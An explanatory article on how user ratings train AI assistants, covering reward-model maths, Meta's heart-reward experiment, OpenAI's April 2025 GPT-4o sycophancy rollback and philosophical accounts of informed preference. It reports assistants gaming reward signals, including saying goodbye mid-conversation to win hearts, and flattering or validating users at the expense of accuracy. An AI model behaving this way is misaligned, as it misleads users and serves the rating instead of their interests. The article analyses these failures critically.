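# Learning from user satisfaction ratings when approval may be uninformed or shaped by few options

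## How a user's rating trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it to answer questions usefully, which requires judgements of which answers are good. The best-known way to use human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model.

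Some of the people who judge an assistant's answers are paid to do so. Others are ordinary users, who tap a thumb or a heart under an answer or give it one to five stars. These users' judgments are called satisfaction ratings. They cost the developer almost nothing and come from the people the answers were meant for, but those people may not know whether an answer was right or may never have seen a better one.

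### From the button to a label

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, reads the answer and taps the thumbs up. The developer stores the rating with the conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, along with details such as the model settings, and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, according to its policy in *Is my data used for training*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may train on the whole rated conversation even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

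The developer now has the question, the answer and the rating. But the user rated the answer before trying it on the jumper, so unless they come back to complain, nobody at the company learns whether the stain came out.

Next, the verdict becomes a numerical label, 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. Most answers get no reaction, so the developer has to decide whether to leave them out or count them as 0. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did the latter with heart reactions at Meta. Counting them as 0 gives the same label to an answer that annoyed the user and one that satisfied a user who closed the window without reacting.

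Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some applications use ratings from users only to compare models, not to train them.

### Fitting the reward model

Training produces far more answers than users could rate, so the developer uses a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings or choices. Its scores then guide the assistant's training. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number.

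For single ratings, write $x$ for the conversation up to the answer, $y$ for the answer, $s$ for the label (1 or 0) and $\theta$ for the reward model's adjustable numbers. The reward model outputs $p_\theta(x,y)$, an estimate of the probability that answer $y$ gets a thumbs up. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the *binary cross-entropy* as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)\sim D}\big[\,s\log p_\theta(x,y) + (1-s)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x,y)\big)\,\big]$$

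Here $D$ is the set of logged ratings, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Since $s$ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms is always zero. If the reward model gave the jumper answer a score of 0.8 and the user tapped thumbs up, the loss for that rating is $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22. If the user had tapped thumbs down, the loss would have been $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61. Each training step adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, so the thumbs up slightly raises the score of this answer and usually the scores of similar answers.

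If many users rate the same kind of answer and a fraction $q$ of them approve, the average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its slope, $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero exactly when $p=q$, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches the approval rate. If 70 out of 100 users liked the answer, the score tends to 0.7, whether or not those 70 were right. Lambert gives the same formula for a model that judges maths solutions, and the algebra is the same whether $s=1$ means "correct", as it does there, or "liked".

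Sometimes an application shows two answers and asks which is better, and paid annotators mostly work this way. The standard tool here is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a positive strength $w$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. Writing each strength as $w=e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves an expression in the difference between the scores. With $y_+$ for the answer the judge chose and $y_-$ for the one the judge rejected:

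$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_+) - r_\theta(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_+)-r_\theta(x,y_-)\big)$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other's.

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of −8 and −9. Even many comparisons therefore can't show whether either answer was good. Lambert likewise notes that, in the data, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

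Star ratings can be used either way. Developers often turn them into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a question with a lower-rated one. They can also preserve the size of the rating gap by subtracting a margin inside $\sigma$, so that an answer rated 5 has to score about three points higher than one rated 2. Lambert reports that Meta did this for its Llama 2 model but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit faded at scale.

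Whichever formula the developer uses, the rating combines many influences into one number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the rater's culture and the interface's design. A user who liked the jumper answer because it was short gives the same 1 as a user who liked it because it was correct.

### From the score to the assistant's behaviour

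Researchers call the assistant in training the *policy*: a rule, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, that gives each possible answer $y$ to a conversation $x$ a probability. Training changes those probabilities so as to make the following quantity large:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward-model score of the policy's answers, where $D$ is now a collection of prompts. For a model fitted to single ratings, $p_\theta$ or a rescaling of it replaces $r_\theta$. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy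 favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate, "a moving, noisy proxy" in Lambert's words. It has learned from answers of a certain kind, so its scores for very different text mean little. Without some restraint, training tends to produce odd text that scores well without being good.

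How strongly do scores move behaviour? The policy that maximises $J$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers about the jumper give the same instructions, but one also compliments the user on asking. If the starting model gives them equal probability and the compliment adds half a point to the score, the optimal policy favours the compliment by odds of $e^{1}$, about 2.7 to 1, with $\beta=0.5$, and $e^{5}$, about 148 to 1, with $\beta=0.1$. Real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it, so a mild preference in the ratings can become a near-constant habit in the assistant. At the lower $\beta$, the penalty does little to prevent this, since a compliment is ordinary text for the starting model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the move is an improvement.

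The simplest way to carry out this step is rejection sampling. The developer has the current model write perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt, scores them all, keeps the best and trains the model further on those. More elaborate methods alternate between writing answers and updating the model. Other methods do without a separate reward model. For example, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation trains the model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

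### Users, paid annotators and inferred reactions

Paid annotators usually follow written instructions from the developer. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were pages long and explained how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Annotators can take time to check a claim if their contract pays for it. But they often judge answers to other people's questions, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match what everyday users care about.

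Users have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They know what they wanted, but they have no instructions and no duty to check anything. The user who rates an answer is also always the person who wrote the prompt, with whatever beliefs it contained. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with prompting the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The concern is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

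Developers can also try to infer satisfaction from users' behaviour. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message and whether the user returns the next day. (They also class hearts as "implicit" feedback, although a user who taps a heart is rating the response as deliberately as one who taps a thumb.) Inferred feedback covers nearly every conversation, while explicit ratings cover few, but developers have to guess what the behaviour means. "Thanks, that's great" may express satisfaction or only politeness, and a user who leaves may have got what they needed or given up.

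Comparing the guess with explicit ratings shows how accurate it is. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated on a five-point scale. They formed 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings and tested how often models could identify the higher-rated one. Random guessing would score 50%. A language model that read the transcripts scored 70%. A model given only measures of how the conversation unfolded, such as timing, repetition and how far it strayed from the user's goal, scored 68%. Combining the two raised the score to 80%.

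That is a real improvement, but it still leaves one pair in five in the wrong order. It matters more here that Gooding and Grefenstette treat the participants' ratings as the truth, so even a perfect score would have predicted only what people said they felt. A conversation that left a user pleased with bad advice would count as a success.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

Human judgments were once the main source of reward in post-training, but developers now use other sources too. For tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests, developers reward correct results directly. For much of the rest, another AI model judges the answers. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using a written set of principles. Anthropic (2026) still describes the values in Claude's constitution as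 the goal of post-training for its current models. Rubrics work similarly, but the model judges answers against a list of criteria specific to each prompt.

Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more and an AI label less than a cent, and he calls AI feedback the default. He also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent and can give all the data the same slant. The rule seems to understate the bias in human ratings, at least those from users, who can all be wrong in the same direction.

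Leading developers still collect human preferences and treat the data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. It also says that chats that users rated with a thumbs up or down may be used in training, but does not specify whether the rating itself serves as a reward. Developers have not disclosed how much the newest models' training relies on human versus AI judgements.

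Developers also need human judgement to find out whether AI judges are any good. Human judgement matters most where answers are hardest to check. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. Much of what people ask an assistant falls between a poem and a maths problem. For example, some answers about whether a tenant should sign a lease are better than others, but no program can mark them, and the tenant's approval is often the only evidence available.

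### When a rating is good evidence of benefit

A user who taps thumbs up has judged that the answer, as they saw it, was good enough. That rating is good evidence that the answer helped them only if they knew what mattered about the answer and its results, and if their standard for "good enough" reflected a fair range of alternatives, including no answer at all.

The first assumption fails easily. A traveller asks an assistant whether she needs a visa to change planes, and it tells her she doesn't. She gives the answer a thumbs up. Three weeks later the airline turns her away at check-in because she has no visa.

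The second can fail even when the user has all the facts about the answer. A man who cannot afford a lawyer asks about a deposit his landlord has kept, and gets one vague paragraph. He knows it is vague but gives it five stars because it is more help than anyone else has offered him.

More data corrects neither mistake. If users merely hit the wrong button at the same rate $e$ for every answer, a true approval rate $q$ shows up as $e+(1-2e)q$. With one slip in ten, 70% becomes 66% and 50% stays at 50%, so the better-liked answer still ranks first as long as fewer than half the taps are slips. The traveller's error is different because everyone who gets the wrong visa answer has the same reason to like it. Ten thousand more ratings would only increase the reward model's confidence that "no visa needed" is the better reply.

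Asking the man with the deposit to compare answers would not have helped either. If he had seen two vague paragraphs and picked one, his pick would still have counted as the winner in the Bradley-Terry loss. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Lambert cites, warned in 1973 against equating what people choose with what they prefer.

Theorists also object to RLHF on the grounds that human preferences are too unstable to fit into one score. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s justifies a single score for people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, and Lambert argues that raters meet essentially none of them. This objection is fair, but it is separate from the problem of uninformed approval. The traveller could prefer "no visa needed" every time she was asked and still miss her flight because the answer was wrong.

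## Choosing a rating signal and its weight in training

A developer who trains an assistant on users' reactions has to choose which reaction to use and how much weight to give it relative to the assistant's other goals. Meta and OpenAI have both described how they did this for assistants with very large numbers of users. Meta published the weights it assigned and most of its results. OpenAI published two accounts of an update that went wrong, and journalists have since reported some of the details those accounts left out.

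### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, lets people press and hold a message to attach a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to satisfaction over a longer period than one message. They admit that the choice often starts from "vibes" and they check it later by looking at the models it produces.

They measured the longer period by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with several factors at once, and controlled for factors such as the number of prompts a user wrote on the first day. A first-day heart ratio ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down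 ratio with 7% lower odds.

These effects are small. If 40% of new users stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 41.9%. If the ratio means hearts per message, an increase of ten percentage points is also very large, because only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The advantage of hearts over thumbs up is even smaller, and Han and colleagues also relied on their own reading of the data, in which hearts tended to go to encouraging, positive replies. That is a questionable reason to prefer hearts if the aim is to learn whether answers helped.

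The regression can't show why giving hearts correlates with returning. Someone who enjoys chatbots may do both regardless of the quality of the answers. The traveller who got the wrong visa answer would also have counted as retained, because she was still satisfied in the second week and didn't reach the check-in desk until the third.

### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues assembled a million training examples, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation. Of these examples, 100,000 had a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, finding 100,000 different messages with hearts takes about 100 million messages.

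Hearts are therefore a hundred times as common in the training set as in real use, and the model's output is not the real chance of a heart. If the sampling depends only on whether a message got a heart, the model learns the true odds multiplied by a constant. With $p$ for the true chance:

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}=\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}=111\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

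A reply with a true chance of 0.1% scores 10%, and one with a true chance of 0.2% scores about 18%. The scores still rank the replies in the right order, which is enough for a training method that picks the best of several.

Having users rate one answer at a time also made little difference. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs.

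Given a message that received a heart and one that didn't, the finished heart predictor scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta saw when it tried those versions on real users. Han and colleagues suggest using the predictor to screen new models before release, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

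The predictor was poor, however, at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. When Han and colleagues read the messages with hearts, they found that many were factual answers that the user *perceived* as correct, so the model had little data from which to learn the difference. They concluded that the predictor was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request. Filtering the training data barely helped with this, so they relied on a separate safety reward to address it.

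### The live test

The heart predictor was one of three reward models. The helpfulness model learned from paid annotators' comparisons on general conversation, instructions and reasoning. The safety model learned from annotators' comparisons of replies to prompts with harmful intent.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. At each step the model generated four candidate replies, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drift. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, and the heart predictor's prompts came from real use. Because the helpfulness model did not score replies to those prompts, a charming but useless answer could score best.

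Han and colleagues then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines their live results with their offline scores.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
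| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with an interval from under 1% to about 19%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%. Percentages don't suit these scores, because they come from a model trained on comparisons, where only differences count. If the figures are raw Bradley-Terry scores, then under the annotators' model the original reply would beat the new one about 52% of the time for a loss of 0.07, and about 56% for a loss of 0.25. These losses are modest for a typical reply, though an average can hide a few bad replies.

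The version with the highest weight had also learned to say goodbye. Users often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times, and each time the assistant wished them well and said goodbye. The replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

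Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure, only at the weight of 0.3. Their own results suggest a less clear threshold. At 0.1, replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example from the 0.1 version, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting.

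Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back, but training on hearts produced an assistant that kept trying to end the conversation. The live test counted hearts, so it doesn't show whether the users who seemed happier stayed longer. Han and colleagues leave training on retention to future work.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The flattery drew the most ridicule, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more serious problems: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

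Within days, OpenAI gave a first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer report of 2 May gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data.

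Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights. But the formula for the optimal policy shows how several changes that look harmless can add up to a large one.

Take two replies that the starting model finds equally likely, one plain and one flattering. Suppose the primary reward takes $a$ points off for flattery, while the thumbs reward adds $b$ points and has weight $w$. Then the optimal policy gives the flattering reply these odds against the plain one:

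$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{flattering})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})}=e^{(wb-a)/\beta}$$

In an invented example with $a=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and no thumbs reward, the model flatters in 0.7% of cases. Adding a thumbs reward with $w=0.2$ and $b=1$ raises that to about 5%, which a tester could easily miss or forgive. Suppose the memory and data changes each add another 0.2 in favour of flattery. Either alone would also give about 5%, but all three changes together give 73%, because they add 0.6 while the primary reward still subtracts only 0.5.

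Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and OpenAI's changes may not have been equal in size. Still, training favors flattery once the sum of $wb$ and any other terms that reward it exceeds $a$, so nobody can judge a safe weight for thumbs ratings without knowing what other signals are used.

The thumbs reward can't be the whole explanation, though. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a late-March version that was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had indicated this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

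An older use of user feedback may account for some of this. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on a method that OpenAI called LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which one they preferred. According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Use of ChatGPT also jumped. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

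### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the April update covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, so a model that agreed too readily with a well-meaning user would not have failed them.

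OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users who hadn't chosen it and comparing their behaviour with other users'. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were also part of the new training reward, so the test partly scored the model on a signal it had been trained to increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of finalists. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

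People who had used HH at length were less sure. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on what they noticed. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some of them worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy in the model before launch. Both accounts may be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result, which would suggest that these judgements had little influence.

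OpenAI launched because the numbers were good, even though some testers were uneasy, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

Test users liked the update, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as it was released, and many people mocked the model. One possible explanation is that test users rated replies one at a time, and a compliment that is pleasant once becomes tiresome by the tenth. People who post complaints also differ from people who click thumbs up or thumbs down, and neither group is a fair sample of all ChatGPT users. OpenAI heard from the complainers only after release.

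### How OpenAI has used ratings since

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an early test phase for volunteers. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

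OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. More than 90 physicians had helped write criteria for judging long conversations. Later that year, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. The new default model, GPT-5, was less effusive, and many users complained that it was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and withdrew it later. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals"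 and gave reaching the top of the LM Arena leaderboard as an example of what that should achieve. Low records that when the Journal asked about this, a spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

The flattery seems to have declined. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, cites OpenAI's own figures showing that sycophantic replies on targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had worked on sycophancy in several ways by then, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from giving ratings less weight. None of these statements includes the current weight.

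### Whether people come back

Both companies have treated returning users as a good sign. Meta used retention to choose its signal, and OpenAI still tracks how regularly people come back, which it treats as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. Retention does provide some evidence of this, because people tend to abandon tools that fail them. It also covers everyone, including the vast majority who never rate anything.

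Return rate has a poor record as a check on ratings, though. HH passed both tests, since users liked it and came back more often. Anything that makes an assistant more pleasant but no more useful will probably raise both measures, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either reflects benefit to users.

Very heavy use can be a bad sign. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study that researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published shortly before the April update. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The comparison doesn't show whether heavy use contributed to those outcomes or whether lonely or troubled people turn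 to a chatbot more. Either way, these users would appear on a retention chart as the product's greatest successes.

Developers can also mistake a satisfied user's absence for dissatisfaction. A user whose jumper comes clean has no reason to ask about wine stains again. OpenAI acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, which is in some tension with a target for daily users.

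### Who rates, on what, and when

Since about 999 in 1,000 Meta AI messages get no heart, the reward model learns largely from who reacts and when. Write $s(x,y)$ for the chance that answer $y$ satisfies the user in conversation $x$, and $a(x,y)$ for the chance that a satisfied user bothers to react. If only satisfied users send hearts, then

$$P(\text{heart}\mid x,y)=s(x,y)\,a(x,y)$$

Suppose a tax answer satisfies 90% of users and a friendly chat satisfies 50%. Of the satisfied users, one in 2,000 sends a heart for the tax answer and one in 250 sends one for the chat. The tax answer then gets a heart 0.045% of the time and the chat 0.2%, so the chat looks more than four times as good if hearts are the only measure.

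In Meta's data, hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Among the most common uses, the largest gains in the live test came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The 28% rise is therefore weak evidence of how people with tax questions fared.

This sort of bias does less damage than it first seems to, however. Training compares answers to the same prompt, and a tax answer never competes with a joke. If the chance of reacting depended only on the topic, it would multiply every candidate's score by the same number and leave their order alone, and picking the best of four would give the same winner. (Methods that use the size of the score would still push harder on the topics where people react more.)

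The problem becomes serious when the answer changes how likely a user is to react. A warm farewell prompts a heart from a user who was already satisfied, so it raises $a$, the chance that a satisfied user reacts, without raising $s$, the chance that the user is satisfied. The reward model is trained only on the product of the two, so it can't distinguish an answer that helped more people from one that prompted more of them to react. A habit learned in one setting can also carry over to another. Hearts cluster at the end of conversations, where farewells are normal, but the assistant began to say goodbye in the middle as well.

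Timing creates a second difficulty. Han and colleagues note that a reaction late in a long conversation doesn't clearly show whether the user liked the latest reply, an earlier one, or the conversation as a whole. Training may then reward a closing "you're welcome" for a good explanation given six turns earlier.

Thumbs bring in unhappy users as well, who may react at a different rate. Say 70% of users are satisfied with an answer, and one in 200 of them taps thumbs up, while one in 50 of the dissatisfied taps thumbs down. Then the share of thumbs up among the ratings is

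$$\frac{0.7\times0.005}{0.7\times0.005+0.3\times0.02}\approx 37\%$$

An answer that most people liked can look like a failure if dissatisfied users are much more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones. If each group's rating rate is the same for all answers, the better-liked answer still gets the higher share of thumbs up. But if an answer's confident tone makes dissatisfied users doubt themselves and not rate it, its share rises even though no more users liked it. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible, but users can only report faults they notice.

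### Setting the weight

Han and colleagues at Meta tried several weights and compared the results. They judged that 0.1 struck a healthy balance because it brought more hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness. This is a sensible procedure, and readers can use the reported numbers to assess the choice themselves. But the researchers knew that the heart predictor was bad at judging facts, and the scores they used to compare the three versions included no separate measure of factual accuracy. The test therefore shows how much less helpful annotators found the responses, but not whether the model gave more wrong answers.

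The 0.1 weight is also specific to Meta's recipe, in which each reward model scored its own prompts, so a developer who copied it would have no reason to expect the same result. In a system that adds the scores for a single reply together, a weight of 0.1 could be negligible or overwhelming, depending on the scale of each score. Meta's heart predictor gave average scores of 0.02 to 0.03, while Meta's helpfulness scores were around 1.5.

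Han and colleagues suggest, but did not try, rewarding hearts only when the reply already scores high on helpfulness. This minimum standard would stop charm from making up for a worse answer, as it can in a weighted sum. They expect that the assistant would then say "bye" only when the user was leaving. The same idea should work for facts if the developer has some way to check them. A reply that told the traveller she needed no visa would fail the check, and its hearts would not count.

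OpenAI's experience suggests that the weight needs retesting whenever something else in the training mix changes. An effect can also build up too slowly for any one test to catch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, a habit with no obvious connection to usefulness. No evaluation score dropped sharply, and the company noticed the habit only as it grew over several generations of models. OpenAI drew the general lesson that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour.

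The developer's test has to rest on something other than users' approval. Altman's LM Arena target is therefore a worrying measure of "better use of user signals". Visitors to the site choose between two answers they have just read, much as ChatGPT users do in the side-by-side comparisons, so a model that had learned to flatter ChatGPT users would probably do well there too. GPT-4o earned record scores on LM Arena a year before OpenAI had to roll it back.

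## Deciding what a better-informed user's approval means

A developer who calls a rating misleading has to say what the user would have thought if she had not been misled. Philosophers and economists faced the same problem when they tried to define what is good for a person as what that person wants, since people often want things because of mistaken beliefs. They disagree about how much to correct those wants.

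A bookkeeper has quarrelled with her manager and is thinking of going freelance. She pastes her employment contract into a chat and asks the assistant for its opinion. It replies that she clearly has the talent and should hand in her notice this week. Delighted, she taps thumbs up. The answer doesn't mention that under her contract she gets an $18,000 bonus if she doesn't resign in the next ten weeks, and that she may not work for the firm's clients for a year after leaving.

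### Preferences corrected by information

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person who has the desire pictures the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at the moments when they matter, while nobody praises, scolds or persuades her. The desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process.

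The bookkeeper would think of the $18,000 whenever she imagined resigning, so her enthusiasm for doing it this week would probably fade. Brandt's test goes further, because he thought many desires come from errors in how people acquired them, such as generalising from an untypical experience. If she longs for independence only because one bad manager convinced her that all employers are bullies, she might lose that desire too. A developer who applied this test would correct what the user cares about as well as what she knows.

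In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. By this standard, the bookkeeper's quarrel matters as well as the bonus, since she might have rated the answer differently after a night's sleep. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, when calculating social good. That is a moral rule about which preferences should count, and a developer who adopts it should keep it separate from any claim about what the user would have said.

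Both accounts give odd results for ratings, because a fully informed person has no use for information. If the assistant had explained the client clause clearly, a bookkeeper who already knew everything would have found the explanation worthless, even though the actual bookkeeper badly needed it.

Peter Railton's version avoids this. In "Facts and Values" (1986), he asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. His example, from "Moral Realism" (also 1986), is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

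The informed bookkeeper, then, says which answer she would want her uninformed self to receive. That answer would surely mention the bonus and the client clause. It might also be encouraging, if she knows she would otherwise put off leaving for another five years. This test fits ratings better than Brandt's or Harsanyi's, because the person who received the answer lacked the facts. But it is harder for a real person to apply, since she has to judge on behalf of someone who doesn't know what she now knows.

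### Is there one informed viewpoint?

David Velleman pointed out in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that the same facts can move people differently depending on the form in which they're presented, and they have to be presented in some form. "You will lose $18,000" and "you would need to stay ten more weeks" describe the same clause, but the bookkeeper might resign after hearing one and stay after the other. Requiring a vivid presentation doesn't settle which form to use, because both can be vivid.

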